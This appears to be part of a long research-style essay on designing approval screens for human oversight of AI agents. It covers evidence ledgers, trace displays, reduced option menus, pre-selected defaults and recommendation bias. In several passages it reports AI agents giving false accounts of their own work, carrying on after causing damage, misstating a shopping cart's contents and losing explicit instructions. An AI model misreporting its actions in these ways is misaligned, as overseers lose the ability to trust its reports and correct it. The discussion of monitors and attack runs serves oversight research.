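The ledger was clearly weak where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe actions with either screen. The number is small, but Hossain and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that one sentence is too short to convey how material passed through several files. A small diagram of the files might do better.

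All of this assumes the statement on the screen is correct, as it was in the experiment. In a separate test without human reviewers, the tracking software found 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It did worse on cumulative violations, finding 69 of 80, and it found 51 of 80 when it could observe only part of the agent's activity. Nobody has yet shown reviewers a confidently worded but wrong statement to see whether they check the evidence behind it, so the link to that evidence is untested as a safeguard.

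The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two agents, blocking every "violation" and "unknown" cut the attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These results suggest asking people mainly about the cases that the software can't settle. Hossain and colleagues propose this, with the missing evidence named on the screen. The results don't prove that the software outperforms people, because the figures come from different scenarios.

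### Twenty unsafe actions in a thousand

In most workplaces, far fewer than half of an agent's proposals are unsafe. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 requests, 20 unsafe and 980 legitimate, and approves each kind at the rates in the experiment.

With the conventional screen, she approves 11 of the 20 unsafe actions (55.0%) and refuses about 82 of the 980 legitimate ones (8.3%). With the ledger, she approves about 5 unsafe actions and refuses about 139 legitimate ones. The ledger prevents around 6 harmful actions but leads her to refuse 57 more legitimate ones, or roughly nine for each harm avoided. If every decision took the median time, the reviewing itself would take a little over nine hours with the ledger, compared with four and a half with the conventional screen.

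Whether the ledger is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It is easily justified when a wrongful approval can leave a household without rent money and a wrongful refusal means that a colleague spends twenty minutes rechecking the file. A programmer who has good backups and loses half an hour to every wrongful refusal might reasonably prefer the quicker screen. With either screen, about nine in ten refused actions are legitimate, and somebody has to deal with the refusals.

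The calculation is an illustration, because reviewers probably don't keep the same approval rates when the mix of requests changes. In the experiment half the actions were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who sees one unsafe action in fifty may grow used to approving, and would then refuse fewer than 139 legitimate actions but let through more than 5 unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues expect this habituation to become the main risk where violations are rare, and call for studies that vary how common violations are.

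### Clearer displays and misplaced confidence

A display that makes an agent's work easier to follow may also make people more confident in a wrong conclusion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions that it shows to the user.

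In the opening study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it using its ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still did not get the right figure. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several doubted what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

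The next study tried three shorter displays of completed tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each display, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than these percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A process can look reasonable in outline even when the agent has made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

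For the final study, the researchers built a display around the specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the trace. Each participant used both this display and the old one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they did so faster with the new display. The differences are given as Hedges' g, which measures them relative to how much the results vary (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). On this scale, the time saving was 0.65. The gain in accuracy was 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. Confidence rose by 0.56 overall and by 0.85 when participants had accepted a wrong answer. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. The participants were also checking finished answers, and people deciding whether an action should go ahead may behave differently.

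Relying on the agent's own account probably contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers followed that account when they prepared the lists of requirements by hand, so participants saw a green tick next to any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the facts came from a record independent of the agent, and the screen showed no verdict. Participants' confidence in that experiment matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it makes sense to be wary of ticks that rest on the agent's word. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that revealed how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

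The assumptions were among the parts that participants valued most. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the ticket price, and only two people using the ordinary trace noticed. An accurate list of the agent's actions would not reveal this assumption, because the agent did not make it in a separate step. The benefits agent likewise assumes that two records with the same name and similar details belong to one person, and the caseworker's whole decision may depend on whether they do.

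Asking a person about every such assumption would be tiresome, so a person or a program has to select the important ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI monitors that try to do this for software projects. One part uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. For each session, the correct answer gives the agent's decision, its effect, the choice that the user should confirm and the supporting evidence. In one example, an agent tidying up after a session was going to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. The same format would suit an approval request, because the reviewer would see a question about whether to lose the data instead of just "clean up session". The monitors did better in most tests when software had first grouped the evidence by activity, but even the best still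 missed many of the decisions. A request that lists no assumptions may therefore still depend on some that the monitor missed.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

An agent's developer can also influence what the agent asks and how it behaves before asking. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, addresses the risk that a model acts on a wrong idea of what the user wants or that a third party misleads it (OpenAI, 2025). The model should work out which of its actions "are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and, where appropriate, check with the user first. To limit the harm from mistakes in carrying out a task, it should control side effects, try to avoid errors of fact and reasoning, and express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same idea to agents, which have to fill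 in details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

If the caseworker's agent followed these provisions, it would treat the match between the two records as an assumption and tell her it was unsure. That would be an improvement on "income data mismatch". But the provisions cover when to ask and how to avoid damage, so a model could follow them and still write a request that is hard to judge. It could admit its uncertainty about the earnings without telling her what would happen if she refused or that the office could ask for a payslip. The model may not know these things.

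Written instructions are also a weak guarantee of what a model will do. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model had not followed explicit instructions. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model during a long session. These were mostly instructions that users had given for a particular project, and a developer's training may influence a model's behaviour more strongly. Still, ordinary software can record or look up the exact action and the files or payments it will affect, so there is little reason to depend on the model's description of them. The model's account is more useful for what the software can't supply, such as why the model proposed the suspension and what it assumed. The office has to add what only it knows, including how long a wrongly suspended household would wait for its money.

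## Reduced option menus

Suppose the caseworker's screen now describes a proposed suspension in full, including the payments it would stop and how long a correction would take. She thinks the evidence is too weak to justify suspending the payment but too strong to ignore, so she looks for the "Request payslip" button she used last month. The button is gone, and nothing on the screen explains why.

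There are at least three possible reasons:

- The option is impossible. The household may already have sent every payslip it has, which leaves nothing to request.
- Somebody considers it unsafe. If the office suspects that a stranger is collecting the payment under a stolen name, a letter to the address on file would warn the wrong person.
- The designer doesn't want her to use it. Payslip requests take weeks, and the office may have promised to clear its backlog by the summer.

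A menu is reduced when the system or its designer removes responses that would otherwise be possible. Leaving out an impossible option therefore doesn't reduce the menu, and the caseworker loses nothing as long as the option really is impossible. Removing an unsafe option may protect people, but it relies on someone's prediction, and the caseworker may know something that contradicts it. If the office removes an option such as asking for a payslip because it is slow, that reason is unrelated to whether a payslip would help in this case.

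A reviewer can't tell from the screen which of the three reasons explains a missing option. The reasons are also easy to misstate. An office that dislikes payslip requests can call them unsafe, and an option described as "impossible" may only be one that nobody has written the software for.

### A proposal that she can only accept or refuse

A missing option does the most damage when the reviewer is left with one proposal and a poor alternative to it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation in local politics. Only an agency, such as a school board, can propose a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already fixed by law, such as zero or last year's amount. The agency wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters prefer.

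In a version for the benefits office, the caseworker has to decide what share of a household's payment to withhold while the office checks the household's earnings. She thinks 50% would be right. The office would like to withhold 100%, and has set up the agent to propose the largest share she will approve. If she refuses, a standing rule withholds 20%. Suppose she dislikes withholding too much and too little equally.

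Refusing would leave the share 30 points below her ideal, so she prefers any proposal that is less than 30 points above it. The agent can therefore propose 80%, and she approves. At 80% she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. If the office adds a "Withhold 50%" button, she presses that instead. The household keeps half of its payment instead of a fifth, although the evidence and her opinion of it have not changed.

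In general, the highest share she accepts is twice her ideal minus the fallback:

| Share withheld if she refuses | Highest share she approves | Share withheld if the menu also offers 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | nothing above 50% | 50% |

The figures are only an illustration, and the formula depends on her disliking both errors equally. With weaker assumptions, Romer and Rosenthal reach the same general result, that the proposer can get more when the fallback is worse for the voters. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how large the new one should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that every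 voter would have preferred something cheaper.

In the benefits office, the log would show that the caseworker approved withholding 80%. A later reader could take this for agreement, even though she thought 80% was far too much and approved it only because 20% seemed no better.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know the fallback. If the caseworker wrongly believes that a refusal withholds nothing, she will accept anything up to 100%, so she needs accurate information about what a refusal does. Telling her only that the office could withhold 50% is less useful, because if she can't select 50%, she still has to choose between 80% and 20%. Knowing that 50% is possible might still lead her to complain to her manager, or to refuse in the hope of a better proposal. Romer and Rosenthal consider only a single vote, but an agent may propose a lower figure after a refusal, and she would need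 to know that too.

In the model, the law sets the fallback and the agency can't change it. But an office may control the fallback as well as the agent and the menu, so it could get approvals by making refusal unattractive.

### Proposers who can't predict a refusal

An office rarely knows exactly what each caseworker will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) extends the model to a proposer who is unsure which proposals the other side will refuse. A proposer that asks for too much may end up with the fallback. The proposer can reduce this risk by offering a menu, from which the other side chooses one option or rejects them all.

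The proposer does best by offering everything between the fallback and its own ideal if, within that range, the person with the veto is more likely to want something near the fallback than something near the proposer's ideal. She then often gets exactly what she wants. If she is more likely to want something near the proposer's ideal, and the proposer cares only about the average result, it does best by offering only its ideal. In cases between these two, the proposer offers less choice when it expects her to agree with it.

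If an office wants its proposals approved and its caseworkers already approve nearly all of them, the office gains little by adding options to the menu. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, already approve the great majority of its permission prompts.

Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with older work on delegation, in which a manager gives a subordinate choices because the subordinate knows something useful. In that work, closer agreement between the two usually leads to more choice, because the manager can trust the subordinate to use it well. An office therefore has a reason to offer its caseworkers more options, even if they seldom refuse, when it values their knowledge of households, but not when it only needs their approval.

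### The drone experiment

These models assume that a reviewer knows what she wants and chooses accordingly. Faas and colleagues tested how people behave when software removes some of their options. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) covers performance and motivation, and *Don't blame me* (Faas and colleagues) covers responsibility. Both papers report the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

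The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, the drone had a problem, such as strong wind, a failed camera or an obstacle. A sound alerted the participant, who watched for ten more seconds before six possible actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named location. Participants then had seven seconds to select an action or reject them all.

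One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe and left four, two or one available. In the first nine situations, exactly one action saved the drone, and the system always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everybody to experience at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility.

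Participants with one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than every other group. Their accuracy resulted from the design, since they could fail only by rejecting the correct action or running out of time. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and the gap grew. After the first situation, the group with two actions rated its autonomy about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than the group with one. After the fifth, the difference was about one point. Participants with one action also found the task less meaningful than those with two or six. They did not report less motivation, but they had worked with the system for only about ten minutes.

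After the final crash, participants with one action felt less responsible for it than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash or been able to prevent it, and for having foreseen or understood it. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

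That conclusion concerns how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are. No action could have prevented the final crash, so participants with six actions had no more power over it than those with one. They still felt more responsible, perhaps because they had chosen an action or because their own mistakes had caused crashes in earlier rounds. A designer could exploit this by giving a reviewer two options, one of them obviously bad. The reviewer might then feel responsible without having had a real choice. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices and say it would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible if the AI left only one suitable option and one unsuitable one.

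Two options didn't produce significantly better decisions than six. One likely reason is that the researchers kept the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study, so the group with two actions had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Having fewer options may have helped at first. In a further analysis, the group with six actions started about 15 percentage points below the group with two, but the gap had almost closed by the ninth situation.

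In the groups with a choice, participants who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because people who were doing well may have felt more in control as a result.

The 2026 paper contains two inconsistencies. In the abstract, Faas and colleagues state that participants' judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but in the results they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. (Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ.) Their counts of cases in which participants rejected every action also differ. Those in the results (22, 11, 6 and 11) add up to 50, but the total in the discussion is 44 out of 2,800. Neither inconsistency affects the main finding about participants' own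 responsibility, and on either count participants rejected every action in less than 2% of decisions.

A more serious limitation for the question of disclosure is that every participant could see which actions the AI had removed and knew that it had classified them as unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would feel more responsible, or decide better, if the removed actions were hidden. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk.

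### The wildfire game

Since the simulated AI in the drone experiment never removed the right action, participants could only match it or do worse. Real systems make mistakes, and a person who still has some choice may correct them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire.

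The game shows a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles at the end. An AI system trained on the game ranks the burning tiles, and the software lets the player select only those near the top of the ranking and displays the others in faded colours.

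The software scales the AI's scores to run from 0 to 1. It always keeps the action with the highest score, and keeps any other action that satisfies

score + small random boost ≥ highest score − margin.

Suppose four burning tiles score 1.00, 0.93, 0.70 and 0. Leaving the boost aside, a margin of 0.10 sets the threshold at 0.90, so the player can choose between the top two tiles. A margin of 0.35 adds the third tile, a margin of 1 allows all four, and a margin of 0 allows only the first. The boost is usually around 0.01, so it affects only borderline tiles. At a margin of 0.10, a tile scoring 0.89 would be included about one time in three. The researchers added the boost so that average performance changes gradually with the margin, which helps them find the best margin with fewer games.

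Players did best with margins between about 0.08 and 0.12, outperforming people playing alone by 29.65% and the AI playing alone by 2.31%. These percentages are based on a measure that roughly counts the tiles lost to fire, so the first appears to mean that players lost about 30% fewer tiles, not that they saved 30% more.

The small but statistically significant gain over the AI shows that a person can improve on an AI system that plays much better than she does. It also qualifies the result of the drone experiment, in which only the group without a choice did better than the rest. Leaving one option works best if the AI is always right, but otherwise leaving a few options that a good AI rates close to its top-rated one can work better, because the player can sometimes see that the second tile is the better choice.

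Even so, the game is very different from a benefits office. Straitouri and colleagues describe it as a toy task and note that high-stakes uses would have to consider safety and fairness. They tested many margins and could measure which worked best because the game produced a score within minutes. The benefits office might wait months to learn whether a suspension was right, and sometimes it would never find out. The researchers also don't report how responsible the players felt.

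If the software rescales the scores for each decision, an action can fall outside the margin and be faded even though it is almost as good as the best one. Suppose the AI must choose one of four tiles, with predicted losses of 40.0, 40.1, 40.2 and 40.3 tiles. After scaling, the scores are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so a margin of 0.10 excludes all but the first. Labelling the other three "unsafe" would badly misrepresent them.

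### When the right option is missing

Averages can hide the harm a reduced menu does to some people. A caseworker who would have correctly requested a payslip may suspend the payment instead because the menu no longer offers that request. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when a person who would have decided correctly alone decides wrongly with the system. They studied systems that require people to choose from a short list of possible answers to a classification question.

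They show how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. The method requires past decisions that people made without the system, and the correct answers. Suppose the office has 1,000 such files, and its caseworkers were right in 800 of them. The office then works out which options the new menu would have offered in each file. If the menu would have left out the right answer in 15 of those 800 files, the estimated harm is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%.

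The estimate assumes that anyone who would have chosen correctly from a longer menu would also have chosen correctly from a shorter one that still contained the right answer. No experiment can verify this, because nobody can make the same decision both ways under identical conditions. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that people on average do at least as well with the shorter menu if it contains the right answer. Under this assumption, the office can calculate only a range for the harm. The lower end is still 1.5%. For the upper end, the office adds the files in which caseworkers chose wrongly although the shorter menu would have contained the right answer. If there were 170 of these, the harm could be as high as 18.5%.

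In data from two earlier studies, the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm. A menu can raise the overall share of correct decisions while causing mistakes that people would not have made alone. The researchers propose choosing menus that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. An office could set this limit before it removed any options, but it would have to decide how many wrongly suspended households it would accept in return for better decisions elsewhere.

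Letting reviewers choose options outside a reduced menu may make their decisions less accurate. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories. A strict menu limited them to the categories the software offered, while a lenient menu also let them select "Other" and pick any category. People consistently gave more correct answers with the strict menu.

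*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains this result. The lenient menu let people choose "Other", so they sometimes found the right answer when the software had left it out. More often, they gave a wrong answer even though the right one was on the menu.

The experiment is good evidence against letting people ignore a menu whenever they like, at least where the software is better at the task than they are. The software's first choice was right for 84.8% of images, compared with 76.0% for people working alone. An office can't assume that its agent has a similar advantage. Images also contain everything needed to label them, whereas a caseworker may know something the agent doesn't from speaking to the household that morning. And the experiment compared what people could select, so it doesn't show that telling them about removed options makes their decisions worse.

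### What the reviewer should learn about removed options

An office can tell the caseworker about a removed option without letting her use it. For the missing payslip button, the screen might read:

"Payslip requests are turned off for this file. The benefits office turned them off in March because replies take too long. Your team leader can turn them back on. If you refuse the suspension, the payment continues and the agent will not propose suspending it again this month."

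The message begins with the fact that an option is missing. Without that fact, the caseworker may conclude that the office has considered the alternatives and that only approval or refusal makes sense. She may also blame herself later for not thinking of a payslip, although she can't fairly be held responsible for an option that nobody mentioned.

The caseworker also needs to know who or what removed an option. A law, an office rule and an AI system's score deserve different amounts of trust, and she would go to different people to challenge them. In the drone experiment, the AI removed the options, and its judgement was always sound. A caseworker who sees only a greyed-out button can't tell whether a lawyer ruled the option out after long consideration or a program did so by instantly calculating a number.

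A reviewer needs to know why an option was removed to judge whether her own knowledge matters. Suppose the office turned off payslip requests because the agent flagged a possible stolen identity. If she met the claimant yesterday and checked his passport, she has evidence against that. If the reason is cost, she has nothing to correct, but she knows that nobody has judged a payslip to be useless in this case. The office should give the real reason even when it is unflattering. If it removed an option because of a score, it should say so, and it should call the option "unsafe" only if somebody has established that the action is dangerous.

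Whether the caseworker can restore the option matters because, as the example of withholding shows, knowing about a better outcome doesn't help a household if she can't select it. Who should be able to restore it depends on why it is missing. If the office removed it for safety, requiring a second person's agreement is sensible. If the office removed it to save time, the argument for letting her restore it herself is stronger, because its absence protects nobody in the case she is reviewing. An office may still have good reasons to limit the time spent on payslip requests, but if it rules them out, it should answer for the consequences.

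Finally, the reviewer needs to know what happens if she refuses, because that determines how bad a proposal she will accept. This is especially important when the menu contains only one proposal. In the drone experiment, participants with one selectable action could reject it, but the drone would then crash. A caseworker is in a similar position if refusing a suspension would leave the household worse off than the suspension would, and her approval is then weak evidence of what she thinks of the proposal.

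### Reasons not to show removed options

Every menu leaves out many options. The caseworker could telephone the employer, visit the household or ask a colleague, and a screen that listed everything the office had decided against would be unreadable. Reviewers skip material when they are tired or short of time, so each line about an unavailable option may distract them from the facts of the case. The office can limit the list to unavailable options that a careful reviewer might have chosen in the case. That requires judgement, and an office that wants to hide an option could decide that no careful reviewer would choose it. As a check, the list could include any option that reviewers used regularly before the office removed it.

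Showing an option can also tempt people to use it. The image experiment suggests that many would restore options when they shouldn't, and a caseworker who distrusts the agent might ask her team leader to turn on payslip requests for every file. This is a good reason to make restoring an option take some effort, but a weaker reason to hide that the option was removed. A reviewer who doesn't know that an option is missing can't report that the agent removed the correct one, so the office would lose a way to discover its agent's mistakes.

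Some details should stay hidden for security. If the software has removed an action because an attacker could use it to empty an account, it would be foolish to explain exactly how, particularly if the attacker might see the screen. The office can usually say that it has blocked an action for security reasons and name someone who can review the block, so the caseworker still knows that the menu is incomplete.

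Greyed-out buttons may also lower the reviewer's morale, because they remind her that someone else has limited her choices. Over a long shift, this could make the work feel pointless. The low ratings in the drone experiment are consistent with this, but every restricted group saw the greyed-out actions, so the ratings may have come from having only one action to select. An experiment that hid the removed actions from some participants could show which explanation is right. Until then, a possible loss of morale is a poor reason to let a caseworker believe she has seen all the options when she hasn't.

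The best argument for leaving removed options off the screen is that the reviewer may not have time to read about them. Someone with seven seconds to save a drone can't read why five actions are unavailable, and trying to read it might cause a crash. She can still learn the rules for removing actions in training and inspect individual removals afterwards. If the software may remove the right action, she also needs a quick way to override it, and she should practise using it before an emergency. The caseworker usually has minutes, and she can read the message about payslip requests in a few seconds.

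## Pre-selected decisions

Suppose the office brings payslip requests back. The caseworker's screen now offers "Approve", "Refuse" and "Request payslip", and a line under each explains what will follow. When she opens a file, "Approve" is already selected. She can choose another answer, but if she just presses "Continue", "Approve" will stand.

In a pre-selected decision, one answer is already marked for the reviewer. Unlike a reduced menu, this doesn't limit a reviewer who judges the file as she would have with no answer marked, but many reviewers will be influenced by the mark.

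### Four forms of pre-selection

Pre-selection takes at least four forms, which leave the reviewer with different amounts to do:

- A ticked box fills in the answer for one file. The caseworker has to confirm it, so she at least opens the file.
- An early recommendation, such as "Recommended: suspend", appears before she has read the evidence. She still has to press a button herself, but she starts from somebody else's answer.
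- Under approval by silence, the suspension goes ahead at five o'clock unless she objects. It can take effect without anyone looking at the file.
- A standing permission decides future cases. If she once selected "Always allow" for suspensions over income mismatches, the agent no longer asks her about them.

Approval by silence matters most when the caseworker gets more requests than she can review. Suppose the agent sends 40 requests a day and she has time for 30. If the office treats unanswered requests as refused for now, ten files wait. If it treats them as approved, ten households lose their payments without any review, and the log shows "Approved" for them just as it does for the files she read, unless the office records silence separately.

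The caseworker gave the standing permission herself, but she may have done so months ago, while handling another household's case. Because the choice was hers, it is easy to mistake for her opinion of the current case.

### Why people keep the choice they find

Defaults, the options that apply unless people choose something else, have a large effect on many kinds of decision, including organ donation and pension contributions. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies that found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is medium to large.

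The simplest explanation is effort, since the caseworker can keep "Approve" with one click, while changing it may take several clicks or a written explanation. She may also read the mark as advice, which is reasonable if the office marked "Approve" because it knows something about such files, but not if a programmer marked it because it came first in the list. She may also fear that she alone will be blamed if she refuses a suspension and the household turns out to have hidden earnings, whereas she can blame the system if she approves one and the household was honest.

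Pre-filled answers can also affect what people look for. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports a study in which domain experts labelled passages of text, some with labels suggested by software. The experts checked the suggestions fairly well, accepting over 99% of the correct ones. Most accepted only 10 to 20% of the incorrect ones, though one accepted 58%. But among passages that needed a label and had no suggestion, the median expert in the group given suggestions labelled 58%, compared with 74% for experts who worked without suggestions. In exit surveys, the experts given suggestions did not think the suggestions had reduced their initiative. A caseworker might likewise check the mismatch the agent found and miss a problem in the same file that the agent didn't raise.

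### A model of costly departures

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the fear of blame. In one example, an algorithm advises a judge on whether to jail or release a defendant. The algorithm has learned from many past cases, but the judge has information it lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court. The judge and the algorithm's designer want the same outcomes, except that the judge suffers an extra loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

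McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a loss. Departing from a recommendation may trigger audits or a public backlash. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure losses from the recommendation.

A simplified version for the benefits office shows what this does to decisions. Suppose that wrongly suspending a payment and wrongly continuing it each cost 10, and that departing from the recommendation always costs the caseworker another 4, perhaps because she has to write a justification. The system recommends suspension, and she thinks the probability that it is wrong is *q*. Her expected costs are:

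- approve: 10*q*
- refuse: 10(1 − *q*) + 4

Refusing is better for her only if *q* is above 0.7, meaning she is more than 70% sure that the system is wrong. Without the extra burden of refusing, she would refuse whenever she thought the system more likely wrong than right.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's own model, she pays the extra 4 only if the departure proves to be a mistake. Refusing then costs 14(1 − *q*), and the threshold is 14/24, or about 58%. The two versions behave differently as the cost grows:

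| Extra cost of departing | Certainty needed if she always pays it | Certainty needed if she pays only when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 58% |
| 8 | 90% | 64% |
| 10 | she has no reason to override | 67% |

Paperwork resembles the middle column, and fear of blame resembles the right-hand column. A caseworker who is nearly certain that a recommendation is wrong has little reason to fear blame for overriding it, since she expects to be right, but she still has to spend an hour on forms. An office that wants its reviewers to override bad recommendations might therefore do well to reduce the paperwork first.

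Suppose the reviewer has 100 files and correctly estimates that the system is 55% likely to be wrong on each. If departing from the pre-selected approval added no burden, she would refuse all 100 and make about 45 mistakes. With an added burden of 4, she approves all 100 under either version and makes about 55 mistakes.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that if reviewers are reluctant to depart from one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should give that kind less often. It can also return "don't know" or withhold its risk score in borderline cases. The judge then gets less information, but she can use what she knows without contradicting a recommendation. In their model, withholding advice in this way can lead to better decisions overall, although it can't fully solve the problem.

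The model shows what follows if people feel such a burden, but it doesn't measure how large the burden is in any real office. It also suggests that an office could address the problem without changing the algorithm, by auditing approvals as often as refusals so that refusing no longer attracts extra scrutiny.

### Recommendations and the evidence people require

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an experiment from March 2026 that tested whether recommendations change how people weigh evidence. It analysed the answers of 290 people in the UK to word puzzles. For each puzzle, participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

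One group had no AI assistance. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One of these got the recommendations alone, one got them with explanations, and one got them with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendations.

Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. They did find a difference in the participants' decision criterion, a measure of how much evidence people want before they say "yes":

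criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person recognises, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent themes that they accept. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A person with a lower criterion says "yes" on weaker evidence. Compared with the group without AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tool. It did not differ significantly in the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation.

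For example, a drop of 0.19 could mean that someone who recognised 30% of real themes and accepted 5% of absent ones now recognises about 37% and accepts about 7%. Because both rates rise, their overall accuracy hardly changes. In the benefits office, the same change would mean catching more households with hidden earnings but also suspending more honest ones. An office that measured only accuracy could miss this change.

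Whether the change is for the worse depends on how serious each kind of error is. Participants without AI were very strict, so a lower criterion brought the others closer to a neutral one. But an office should worry that the design of the screen, rather than a decision by someone responsible, would have changed how much evidence a suspension requires. The criterion measures how readily people said that a theme was present, not how readily they followed the AI.

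Benk and Miller report that participants with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible. But all the participants were lay people solving puzzles, so this is weak evidence about trained caseworkers. No group answered first and then saw the recommendation, so the experiment supports exploring the evidence without a recommendation more directly than it supports delaying one. Participants who explored the evidence spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

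### When refusing takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Training materials mention recommendations about deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. Officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

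The Home Office says IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool". In an account quoted by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, it says that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, with no targets for either. An official may be free to reject a recommendation and still find that rejecting it takes more work than accepting it, especially with a backlog of cases. In a statement about a complaint by Privacy International, representatives of affected clients report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons, which the design permits. None of this shows how often officials accept a wrong recommendation, and the Home Office may have changed the tool since.

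A person facing deportation needs to know why a reviewer accepted the tool's recommendation more than anyone needs to know why a reviewer rejected one. It is still reasonable to argue for asking reviewers to explain only their rejections, because those reasons can show the office where its tool goes wrong and there may be too many acceptances to explain.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a similar imbalance in work with 2,784 people, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen presented a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

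Participants who had the extra work of entering a correction flagged fewer figures. They missed more real errors, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. Looking up the right figure may have shown some participants that the AI's figure was correct.

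Equal accuracy would do little to reassure the benefits office, because a missed error can do far more harm than a mistaken objection. Where losing corrections is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct what the first group flags. The caseworker could then press "Refuse" without working out the household's true income.

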